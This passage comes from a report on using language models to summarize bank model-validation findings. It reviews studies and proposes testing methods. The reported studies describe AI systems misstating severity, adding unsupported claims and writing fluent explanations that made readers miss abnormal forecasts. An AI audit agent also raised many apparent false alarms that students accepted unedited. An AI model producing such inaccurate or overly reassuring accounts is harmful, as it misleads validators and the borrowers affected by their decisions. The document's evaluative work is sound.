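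With the best prompts, the models put 49.6% of the flaws in the right severity class, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the flaws too high, and one rated 91% of them too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

Feng and colleagues examined four reports and found that the language models treated possible damage as actual damage and assumed the worst when information was missing. A low rating requires evidence that nothing worse can happen, which a report rarely contains. The same errors could distort a vulnerability summary. For example, a language model could change "may increase losses in a downturn" to "increased losses in a downturn", or write that the model under review fails on a group that nobody tested.

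Most of the models in the main experiment are old, but in a small follow-up, Claude Opus 5.5 still inferred from one report that an attacker could take over an account, which the report's author had not claimed. It rated the flaw 6.1, then 4.2 when the input separated observed effects from claimed consequences. Neither rating is clearly better, because the two published ratings of that flaw were 8.1 and 3.5.

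Whether a summary overstates or understates a weakness may also depend on who wrote the source. Researchers who report security flaws typically earn more for severe ones, so they have a reason to stress what could go wrong. The developer of a credit model has a reason to play down its weaknesses, and a language model that adopts the tone of the developer's documents might understate them too.

In studies of news and reviews, summaries changed the tone in different directions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the articles supported about 83% of the sentences in the summaries, and that the summaries expressed less negativity, anger and fear. In a vulnerability summary, a calmer tone could hide a serious problem. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models tested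 changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of summaries and tended to play down praise in product reviews.

No published tests appear to cover severity wording in summaries of audits or model validations. The existing studies give reason to check for both overstated and understated severity, but they can't show which is more common.

### Unequal treatment of groups

The distortions described so far could affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this with explanations of 100 unfavorable decisions from each of four datasets, which cover German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law school applicants. The predictive models had not used protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, and the prompts stated this.

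Five language models explained each decision under three conditions. In the first, the prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes, and in the second, it withheld them. In the third, it gave a false value for one protected attribute, for example by presenting a girl as a boy, and left the rest of the profile unchanged.

If changing only the label changes the explanation, the label caused the difference. If people from two groups get different explanations despite having the same label, the difference must come from their other characteristics, such as work experience or grades. The table shows one example each for faithfulness, coverage and tone.

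| Measure | First group, true label | First group, false label | Second group, true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: correct direction for the strongest factor (employees aged 21–30, then 31 and over) | 34% | 32% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: share of protected attributes mentioned (non-white, then white law applicants) | 38% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1: tone score (girls, then boys) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

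In the first row, presenting younger employees as older made almost no difference, so their profiles caused the errors. GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed the effect of having one to five years of experience, and 69% of the younger employees had that much experience, compared with 16% of the older ones. Women were also more likely than men to have one to five years of experience, and the direction was correct for 37% of women and 70% of men. In the other two rows, the false label removed almost all of the difference between the groups.

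Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, none of them in texts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. When the prompt withheld protected attributes, Mistral Large got 92% of signs right for students in good health and 83% for those in poor health, while Ministral 14B got 75% and 56%.

There were 34 significant differences in coverage, half of them in texts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five models' texts included nearly all of the three main factors, so the differences were in the other features covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts for law applicants often included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role in the decision, and this appeared about three times as often for non-white applicants as for white ones. The disclaimer used up part of the 250-word limit. Texts for non-white applicants covered 15% of the remaining features when the prompt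 disclosed protected attributes, compared with 28% when it withheld them. Only three features remained, so the average loss was less than half a feature per text.

In a more harmful example, GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28% of the students in poor health but to only 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, which contradicted the prompt. When the researchers falsely labeled healthy students as being in poor health, mentions rose from 2% to 44%.

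The six significant differences in tone were small. The score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total of both. In a text with 20 such words, switching one from positive to negative would lower the score by 0.1, which is more than the 0.07 gap between boys and girls. The word list was also designed for product reviews and counts "risk" as negative, though almost any credit report will use the word.

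Some of these 59 differences are probably due to chance, because the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only within each combination of dataset, language model, group comparison and type of measure, and there were hundreds of combinations. They also found no clear cause for six of the 19 differences in faithfulness. The examples in the table are more convincing because the comparisons with false labels support them.

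Using more faithful models removed the differences in faithfulness between groups, and withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and tone. But withholding them also made GPT-4o mini misstate employees' outside job offers, an error described earlier, more often (20 of 38 cases, up from 6). Only the two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups, and only when protected attributes were withheld. With just 100 people from each dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. It also used only one prompt template, so it doesn't show whether better instructions would help.

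A language model could describe a 45% miss rate more gently for one group than for another while reporting every number correctly. A bank can't simply prevent this by withholding group labels from a report on a whole model, because the reader needs to know which groups that model fails on. A validator could check for such differences by swapping two groups' labels in the table and comparing the wording of the summaries.

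### Whether people do better

Language models generalized more often than human experts in the best comparison of the two, though human authors may also exaggerate, soften and omit findings. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with human summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized.

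Human writers may change the certainty of findings less often than language models do. Belem and colleagues applied their LLM judge to news texts that people had written about the same scientific findings. It detected changed certainty in 24% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the five language models in their main experiment. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and goals. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) also found that news summaries by language models often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis, than human-written ones.

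People make other kinds of mistakes. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers associated human summaries with grammatical errors and missing words, such as "inhalation of 100%" without "oxygen", and associated AI with an absence of errors and omissions. But they valued the specialists' judgments, for instance that it was too early for a definitive conclusion. A validator can add such a judgment to a draft, while a language model that has only the test results may have no basis for it.

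None of these comparisons involves the validators who write validation reports now. Validators may soften a finding to avoid a dispute with the model's developers, but how often they do so is unknown, so it is too early to claim that language models would be worse.

A language model's summary can also lack caveats because the text it was given left them out. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The abstracts had apparently left out some of the papers' caveats. A bank that wants a summary of a validation report should therefore give the model the full findings, because the executive summary alone may lack qualifications that a risk manager needs.

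## Experiments on readers' decisions

A summary can keep every caveat and still fail to help its reader, but much of the research on written explanations measures only the quality of the text.

In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), two language models graded 660 explanations of forecasts. The grades depended mostly on which language model had written the explanation. Giving the writing model SHAP or LIME attributions slightly improved the grade for relevance to experts and no other grade, because the model could write a coherent explanation from the context alone. A high grade is therefore weak evidence that an explanation conveys anything about the model it describes, and even weaker evidence that it improves a decision.

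### Five experiments with language models as readers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of this quality help with decisions. They used two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers instead of people. The same two models had written the explanations, and the prompt told them to judge as someone with limited knowledge of machine learning.

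The tested model predicted a household's weekly electricity consumption near Paris from its consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, both language models wrote up to six bullet points to explain to a layperson why the model had made its prediction and how far to trust it. Five experiments produced 2,730 judgments, most of them with a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

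In the first experiment, the readers estimated whether the forecast was off by less than 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or more. They always saw the forecast and the model's inputs.

| Additional information | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP attributions | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Overall performance figures | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| Both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Both, plus the written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

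Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the text. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with the text than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference comes from responses that were counted as wrong because the researchers' program could not extract a confidence rating from them. This happened in 38 of 240 responses with the text and 13 of 120 without it. Among the remaining responses, accuracy was about 47% with or without the text.

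The text's effect on confidence was not significant either (p = 0.62). Most of the increase came from the numbers, which raised average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81 before readers saw any explanation. Yet the paper's abstract describes the explanations as "inflating self-reported confidence". The paper also reports that confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90, but the numbers alone had brought it to 3.83.

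The task may also have been too hard for any text to help. The error was between 5 and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the language models under any condition. The prompt told the models not to default to a safe middle answer, which may have lowered their accuracy. If the size of the error can't be inferred from the available information, a failure to improve accuracy is weak evidence against explanations in general.

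### Explanations of the wrong forecast

The second experiment asked the same question but added a placebic explanation, which looks like a real one but contains nothing relevant. The idea comes from psychology, where Ellen Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people often accept a justification without noticing it is uninformative. In this experiment, the placebo was a genuine explanation of a different week's forecast. All readers also received the attributions and performance figures.

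| Explanation | Correct | Average confidence | DeepSeek-R1's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| Of this week's forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The correct explanation significantly raised confidence. The placebo had a borderline effect (p = 0.051), which did not differ significantly from that of the correct explanation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content.

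The average results fit that conclusion, but the results for individual readers don't. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose three times as much with the correct explanation as with the placebo, while GPT-4o's rose only with the placebo. Failing to find a difference between two texts also doesn't show that they have the same effect. This was the only one of the five experiments in which the text significantly raised confidence, and the increase was 0.14 points.

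Experiments provide better evidence that empty explanations can persuade people. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), one study of a system that recommends healthy choices found that empty ("placebic") explanations changed trust as much as real ones did. In another study, empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier.

An explanation's content can still affect what people learn. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes chess experiments in which players did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. In their account of this research, Lukassen and colleagues note that users nevertheless rated the two kinds as equally satisfying.

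### Predicting what the model will do

In the third experiment, Lukassen and colleagues changed the three most influential inputs and asked readers whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Readers were right 53.3% of the time with the attributions alone and 57.9% with the explanation added. In the fourth, readers studied five past weeks with known errors, with or without explanations, and then judged a new week that had no explanation. Their accuracy was 40.5% if they had studied explanations and 36.4% if they had not.

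Neither gain was statistically significant, and average confidence hardly changed. But the experiments were too small to rule out a useful benefit. In the third, the data were compatible with explanations doing anything from lowering the odds of a correct answer by about a fifth to more than doubling them. The abstract's statement that explanations "do not improve task accuracy" is too strong, because the researchers only failed to detect an improvement.

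In the third experiment, readers' confidence did become a slightly better guide to which answers were right when they had the explanations. Their average confidence with the explanations was 4.13 when they were right and 3.82 when they were wrong, compared with 4.02 and 3.91 without them.

### Faithful explanations of abnormal inputs

The fifth experiment bears most directly on vulnerabilities. Lukassen and colleagues made a second version of each of the 60 weeks, with past consumption set unrealistically low before a cold week and unrealistically high before a warm one. They reran the forecasting model, recalculated the attributions and had the language models write new explanations. The readers then decided whether each forecast was reliable.

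| Inputs | Explanation | Both readers correct on average | DeepSeek-R1 correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Normal | Yes | 98.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Abnormal | No | 30.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| Abnormal | Yes | 15.0% | 29.2% | 0.8% |

Explanations halved the share of abnormal cases that the readers recognized, a clearly significant effect. Nearly all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-4o called almost every forecast reliable with or without an explanation. Explanations made the readers more likely to call both normal and abnormal forecasts reliable, which may account for both the small gain in the second row and the large loss in the fourth.

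The explanations could do this without containing any false statements. Lukassen and colleagues describe them as faithful to the attributions, which were correct for the abnormal inputs, but the texts made the forecasts sound sensible. Suppose a software error entered applicants' monthly incomes into the invented credit model as yearly incomes. A faithful explanation could state that low income raised the predicted risk, and it would pass a check of its signs and ranks.

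Part of the reassurance may come from the request to explain how much confidence the forecast deserves. In a published example with normal inputs, GPT-4o told the reader to trust a forecast of 175 kilowatt-hours, within a margin of about 25. The household used 208, which was outside that margin. GPT-4o had based the margin on the forecasting model's average performance, which is a poor guide to the error in a single week, especially an abnormal one.

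Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. In their experiment, a program that compared inputs with their past range would have flagged every abnormal case, because they had set the latest week's consumption in those cases about 20% below the lowest or above the highest value on record.

These results may not hold for risk managers. The study covered one household and one forecasting model, and each explanation was about a single prediction. The readers were language models that always had the attributions and could process them easily, whereas a manager without a summary may have only a table they can't use. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the gap between an explanation's quality and its usefulness is larger for people, because fluent text sways them more. The gap could also be smaller, because people have more to gain from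 having the numbers put into words.

### Whether people understand more

A table that readers don't understand can also mislead them. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under EU data protection law, participants described a SHAP chart as "uninformative" or "too difficult for me". Two thought such charts could be misleading, and one said they usually understood written text better than plots.

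Adding text makes these charts seem clearer, especially to laypeople. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople's average clarity rating rose from 1.55 for the chart alone to 2.64 with a generic explanation and 3.28 with one adapted to the context. Doctors' ratings rose from 3.25 to 3.9 and 4.2. The doctors could already interpret the chart and preferred short texts.

The best evidence that written explanations improve understanding comes from a 2025 experiment by David Martens and colleagues, which Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. General users found written explanations of SHAP results more convincing than the results alone in 93% of cases. Their objectively measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly. The explanations did not change how often users agreed with the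 model's decisions.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested a more recent language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* They showed 128 people charts from seven models, including one for credit risk, both with and without the language model's explanation. With the explanation, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven models. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, which fits the results for laypeople and doctors.

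But Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the charts, and they acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, a difference that was not significant, so some may have skimmed the text or paid less attention to the chart.

The texts also gave readers reasons for trust that were not in the charts. One explained an image that highlighted a suspected defect on a circuit board, and added that such images had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. This could increase a reader's trust without improving their understanding of the image. A vulnerability summary that opened with a credit model's good overall performance could have the same effect.

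### Following wrong advice

Understanding a model better doesn't guarantee better decisions. Studies of explanations had conflicting results even before language models wrote the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which explanations seemed to help people use AI advice efficiently, and a 2021 study in which they made people rely more on the advice when it was wrong. In the experiment mentioned earlier, fraud analysts were less accurate with LIME and SHAP than with the raw data alone, according to Lukassen and colleagues.

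Reviews of this research also seem to disagree. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved performance, while Marusich and colleagues cite one in which explanations often brought no improvement over the AI's prediction alone. Both can be true, since the prediction alone may be why people who receive it with an explanation do better than people who receive no help. A study of whether explanations are useful therefore needs a comparison group that receives everything except the explanation.

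He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) included such a group in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The control group saw only the prediction. The other groups could also explore SHAP and four other kinds of explanation on a dashboard, in one of two chats with preset options, or in a free conversation with an agent based on GPT-4.

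| Help with the decision | Final answers correct | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Preset chat | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Preset chat that discussed the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than someone who always followed the AI. But people who talked to GPT-4 behaved very differently. They abandoned nearly nine out of ten correct answers when the AI disagreed. They were also somewhat more likely to accept the AI's correction when their own answer was wrong (48%, compared with 35% in the control group), which largely offset the harm.

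Participants didn't learn more about the AI system from the conversation either. They named the three features that had influenced them most, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP ranking. The match was significantly worse in the GPT-4 group than in the other groups with explanations, although the GPT-4 group spent the most time on the study (62 minutes on average, compared with 22 in the control group).

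The experiment by Marusich and colleagues used fixed text rather than a conversation, so it is closer to the format a bank would use. GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold, and 320 people decided whether to follow the prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a short explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

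Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when they saw explanations, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance, so avoiding persuasive language would not have prevented the effect. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

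These findings may not apply directly to vulnerability summaries, partly because the texts argued in favor of a prediction, whereas a vulnerability summary describes where a model fails. Such a summary could make readers more skeptical of the model, which is often what a bank needs. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, criticizes the emphasis on raising trust because that emphasis neglects the use of explanations to identify wrong predictions. Even so, readers could rely too much on the summary itself.

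Explanations have helped people in some professional settings. Besides the circuit-board inspections, Truss and colleagues cite a radiology study in which a language model's explanations improved diagnoses compared with no such support. To check an explanation, an inspector can look at the highlighted part of the board and a radiologist can return to the scan. A validator could make a similar check if a summary pointed to a particular row of a table rather than giving only a general verdict.

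### Audits with drafts written by AI

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a validator's work. In it, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, once without help and once with three AI agents that suggested tests, assessed the chatbot's replies and drafted reports. Each student had 12 minutes per round, and most had no experience with this kind of testing.

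The agents helped students find failures, raising the average share of tests that exposed one from 4.0% to 14.2%. Students also tried a wider range of approaches. This is a substantial benefit for people who don't know where to start. But some students found that the suggestions narrowed their thinking, because they began to write their own tests in the same style.

Students submitted 150 of 160 agent-drafted reports without editing them. The agent that assessed replies reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. Students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity when they worked with the agents, compared with 14% when they worked alone.

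Many of these accepted findings were probably false alarms. Only 51 of the 310 exchanges exposed a failure, by the study's own count of successful tests. The two counts may use different standards, but that could hardly explain a fivefold difference. Some students also complained that the agent reported harmless behavior. One student said after using the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

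An unedited draft may be correct, and Park and colleagues did not plant errors to see who would catch them. Students in a classroom also have less at stake than a validator who signs a report. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will correct errors in a summary. Some regulators already doubt that safeguard.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems in online retail. They needed more than a list of failures to act on. They wanted to know what the audit had covered, how each finding came about and whether they could reproduce it after a repair. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. They were asking for something similar to the traceability that effective challenge requires at a bank, but interviews can't show whether this information would have improved their decisions.

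### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a summary written by a language model changes validators', auditors' or risk managers' decisions to approve, restrict or reject a model. The existing studies use laypeople, students or language models as readers, and most concern single predictions. Professionals might rely less on the text because they know the subject, but explanations made the professional fraud analysts less accurate.

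Approving a model also differs from judging a loan application. Validators can request more tests, question the developers and discuss their doubts with colleagues, and their decision affects thousands of borrowers. A useful summary would make them more likely to restrict models with serious weaknesses but no more likely to reject sound ones. For the invented credit model, it's still unknown whether a manager who reads about the 18 missed defaults would be more likely to reconsider lending to the self-employed than one who has only the table.

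## How to test a summary before relying on it

A bank has no experiment to show how reliable these summaries are, but it can test its own. Before the language model writes anything, the testers choose test results they have already confirmed and write down which findings a summary must contain. They also fix the prompt and the version of the language model, since the error rate depends on both.

### Checking five sentences claim by claim

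For the invented credit model, the evidence is the table of missed defaults. The testers decide in advance that every summary must report three findings:

- the model missed 18 of 40 defaults among self-employed borrowers (45%);
- it missed 22 of 160 defaults among all other borrowers (14%);
- the 95% interval for the self-employed runs from 31 to 60%.

Fixing the list early matters because a finding is easy to dismiss as minor once a fluent summary has omitted it. The testers also decide what words such as "slightly" may mean. They might allow "slightly higher" for a miss rate up to 1.25 times the comparison rate, "clearly higher" for up to twice the comparison rate, and "much higher" for anything above that.

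Suppose the language model then writes this summary:

> The test data contained 200 defaults, of which the model missed 40. The overall default rate was 20%. The model missed 18 of 40 defaults among self-employed borrowers, a slightly higher rate than the 14% among all others. Fluctuating incomes explain the difference. Lending more to the self-employed would lower the overall miss rate.

The testers split the summary into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own and link each claim to the table cells that would support it.

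| Sentence | Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There were 200 defaults | Everyone, defaults: 200 | Right |
| 1 | The model missed 40 | Everyone, missed: 40 | Right |
| 2 | The default rate was 20% | None (20% is the share missed) | Wrong label |
| 3 | The model missed 18 of 40 among the self-employed | Self-employed: 18 of 40 | Right |
| 3 | The rate among all others was 14% | All others: 14% | Right |
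| 3 | The rate for the self-employed was higher | 45% against 14% | Right |
| 3 | The difference is slight | 45% is 3.3 times the other rate | Wrong severity |
| 4 | Fluctuating incomes explain it | None | Unsupported |
| 5 | More such lending would lower the miss rate | It would rise | Wrong direction |

Five of the nine claims are right, but only one of the five sentences is free of errors. An error rate therefore means little unless the testers state whether they counted claims, sentences or whole summaries.

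A program can check most of this table using fixed rules. It can look up names and numbers, compare two rates to test the word "higher", and divide one by the other to test "slightly". Checking the last sentence requires the earlier calculation in which more lending to the self-employed raised the overall miss rate. A program can do this only if the testers foresaw that kind of claim; otherwise a person has to do it. No cell of the table could support the fourth sentence, so the testers delete it or mark it as a guess.

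The summary covers two of the three required findings, because it omits the interval. Its coverage is therefore 67%.

The second sentence shows why a program must check what a number measures as well as its value. The 20% figure does appear in the table, so a program that only searched for it would accept the sentence. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, studied this kind of error in questions about Indian mutual funds. In one test, they asked GPT-4.1 for the money flowing into a category of funds and gave it a record whose "growth" field held the change in the funds' assets. GPT-4.1 reported that change as the inflow, giving a figure 2.9 times too high.

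Clearer field names did not reliably prevent mislabeling. Accurate names cut the number of mislabeled figures from 42 to 10 of 54 when the record concerned a different company or fund, but only from 59 to 57 of 72 when the figure was closely related to the one requested. This part of the study used three small models. A bank that renames a column from "rate" to "share of defaults missed" should still check that the summary doesn't call it the default rate.

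### Tests that change the evidence

A summary can match the table only because the language model would have written the same thing without it. To check for this, the testers change the evidence and generate the summary again.

| Change | New evidence | What the new summary should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original table | Report the same findings |
| Reverse a direction | Missed: 4 of 40 self-employed (10%), 36 of 160 others (22.5%) | State that the model does better on the self-employed |
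| Double a severity | Missed: 36 of 40 self-employed (90%), 58 of 200 overall (29%) | Update every affected figure and use stronger wording |
| Delete a finding | Only the row for everyone | Omit the self-employed, without claiming that all groups fare equally well |
| Use neutral labels | "Segment A" and "Segment B" | Report the same numbers and direction, with no explanation based on incomes |
| Reorder the rows | The same numbers in a different order | Still put the most serious finding first |

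The testers have to recalculate the totals after each change, or the new table will be inconsistent. They also have to recalculate the prediction when they change an attribution. If they change the attribution for a long credit history from −8 to +8 points, the prediction has to rise from 35% to 51%, and the summary should state that the credit history raised the risk.

Planted numbers also have to look like the real ones. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) changed single figures in the financial statements of 43 large US companies and asked language models to find the inconsistencies. One model caught every planted error when the altered figures had decimals that the rest of the statement lacked, but only 79% when they were rounded to match.

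Neutral labels help find the cause of a direction error. If the error disappears when "self-employed" is replaced with "Segment A", associations with the name probably caused it. If the error remains, the language model is more likely to be misreading the table.

Reordering the input is worth testing because its layout can affect what a reader sees first. Yadav and colleagues gave eleven recent language models tables of returns for two versions of the same fund. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both versions, the version in the table's first column came first. Swapping the columns changed which version came first in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. They did not test whether readers act on the first figure. A bank can avoid the problem by sorting its results by severity before putting them in the prompt.

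Because summaries vary from run to run, testers need to compare the results after each change to the input with the results of plain reruns. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) do this for language models that grade texts. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on a simple repeat from the share that change after an alteration. If 5% of summaries lose a required finding on a plain rerun and 25% lose it when the rows are reordered, the new order accounts for about 20 percentage points.

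### How many checks, reruns and readers

If a summary contains 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

so almost one summary in five would contain an error.

Showing that the error rate is as low as 1% takes a fairly large test. If testers check n independent claims and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value p for which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

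(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If testers check 300 claims and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 1,170 independent checks without an error to support the statement that a 20-claim summary has at least a 95% chance of being entirely right.

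The same arithmetic applies to suppliers' claims. In Panda's study, the model that caught 79% of the rounded errors raised no false alarms, but it checked only 43 correct statements, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.7%.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but in summaries they often aren't. A language model that misreads a column may get every claim about it wrong. This clustering makes the 82% figure too low. At the extreme, if all 20 claims in a summary were right or wrong together, 99% of summaries would be entirely right and 1% entirely wrong.

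Clustering makes the 1% bound too optimistic, because 300 claims from a few summaries contain less information than 300 unrelated ones. A common correction is

effective number of claims = claims / (1 + (claims per summary − 1) × correlation)

If 15 summaries contain 20 claims each and errors in the same summary have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims are equivalent to about 103 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.9%. If the correlation is 1, they are equivalent to only 15, and the bound is 18%.

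Errors can also concentrate in one type of claim. In earlier experiments, language models were most likely to misreport the direction of a result when that direction was surprising. If only 10 of the 300 claims were of this type and testers found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for this type would still be 26%. Testers should therefore deliberately include many surprising results and report their error rate separately.

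Testers also need to plan how many times to rerun the language model. If it omits a required finding in 10% of its summaries, they need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once.

The last step is to compare the decisions of validators who have only the table with those of validators who also have the summary. The test should include sound models, models with serious weaknesses, and a few summaries with planted errors to show how often readers notice mistakes. Suppose half of the readers with only the table restrict a weak model. The test then needs about 90 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among those with the summary, at the usual 5% significance level. Few banks have 180 validators available. Each reader could judge several models instead, but one person's judgments are correlated, so extra judgments from the same reader add less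 information than judgments from new readers.

### A loop that generates, checks and repairs

Instead of discarding a faulty draft, a bank can have a program send it back for revision. He and Martens tested this in March 2026 on their 100 explanations of single predictions. Their system assigns up to four roles:

- The narrator writes the text and revises it.
- The evaluator uses the extraction method described earlier to report which ranks, signs and values don't match the SHAP table.
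- The critic adds the correct entries and instructions for fixing the text.
- The coherence agent suggests ways to make the text flow better.

In one version of the critic, a program wrote the instructions using rules. In the other, a language model condensed those instructions into a shorter message. Each system used the same language model for all of its roles. Systems with a coherence agent always made two revisions, while the others stopped when the evaluator found no more errors or after two revisions.

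With the rule-based critic, most of the improvement came in the first revision. The table gives the percentage of correct ranks.

| Language model | Start | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.2 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 88.5 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.7 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 | 91.2 | 93.0 |

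All five started from the same texts, so the differences in the first column come from the evaluators. After two revisions, 98% to 100% of signs were correct.

The next table shows how many of the 100 texts the evaluator still considered faulty after the second revision.

| Language model | No critic | Language-model critic | Rule-based critic | Language-model critic and coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
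| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 |

Across the five models, 44 texts remained faulty with the language-model critic and 42 with the rule-based critic, so the extra language model had no visible benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better without a critic, apparently because they could find the correct entries in the original prompt. The other three models needed explicit instructions.

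The coherence agent did clear harm. For example, it suggested grouping all the favorable factors together, which broke the order of importance, and it sometimes suggested reversing a factor's effect to fit common sense. A bank that wants smoother prose should rerun its checks after the last stylistic edit.

These results are less certain than they look in the tables, because the same evaluator guided the revisions and measured their success. A text could count as repaired once the evaluator stopped flagging it, even if it was still wrong. He and Martens checked for false alarms but not for missed errors, saying there were too many unflagged texts to check by hand. When they allowed nine revisions, the evaluators still flagged 27 texts across the five models, and 23 of those flags were arguably false alarms. A bank should therefore measure the final error rate with a checker that took no part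 in the repairs, ideally a person who reviews a sample of the texts that passed.

The researchers also had all five language models extract the claims and took the majority version. This reduced the number of flagged texts for most of the systems, but not for those based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was better at extraction than the models that outvoted it.

Using a language model to correct a summary probably works best for simple errors. In tests on financial reports, *FinReasoning* found that language models explained errors better than they corrected them, by 9.7 points for factual errors and 24.3 points for errors of logic. A wrong figure is easier to fix than a paragraph that draws the wrong conclusion from it.

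### Language models as graders

When no rule can check a claim, banks may turn to an LLM judge. Its accuracy on numbers depends mostly on whether it is given the correct answer. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025), a judge given the correct answers to questions about tables recognized 95.8% of the right responses and 98% of the wrong ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, found a similar accuracy of 92.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Without the correct answer, the text under review could lead the judge to overlook errors.

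Even then, judges can make mistakes with units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of three older judges on mathematical answers. Gemma 2 27B had a false-pass rate of 15%, and GPT-4o wrongly failed 10% of the answers it should have passed. Every mistake involved units. Validation reports contain many similar expressions that are easy to confuse, such as 5% and 5 percentage points.

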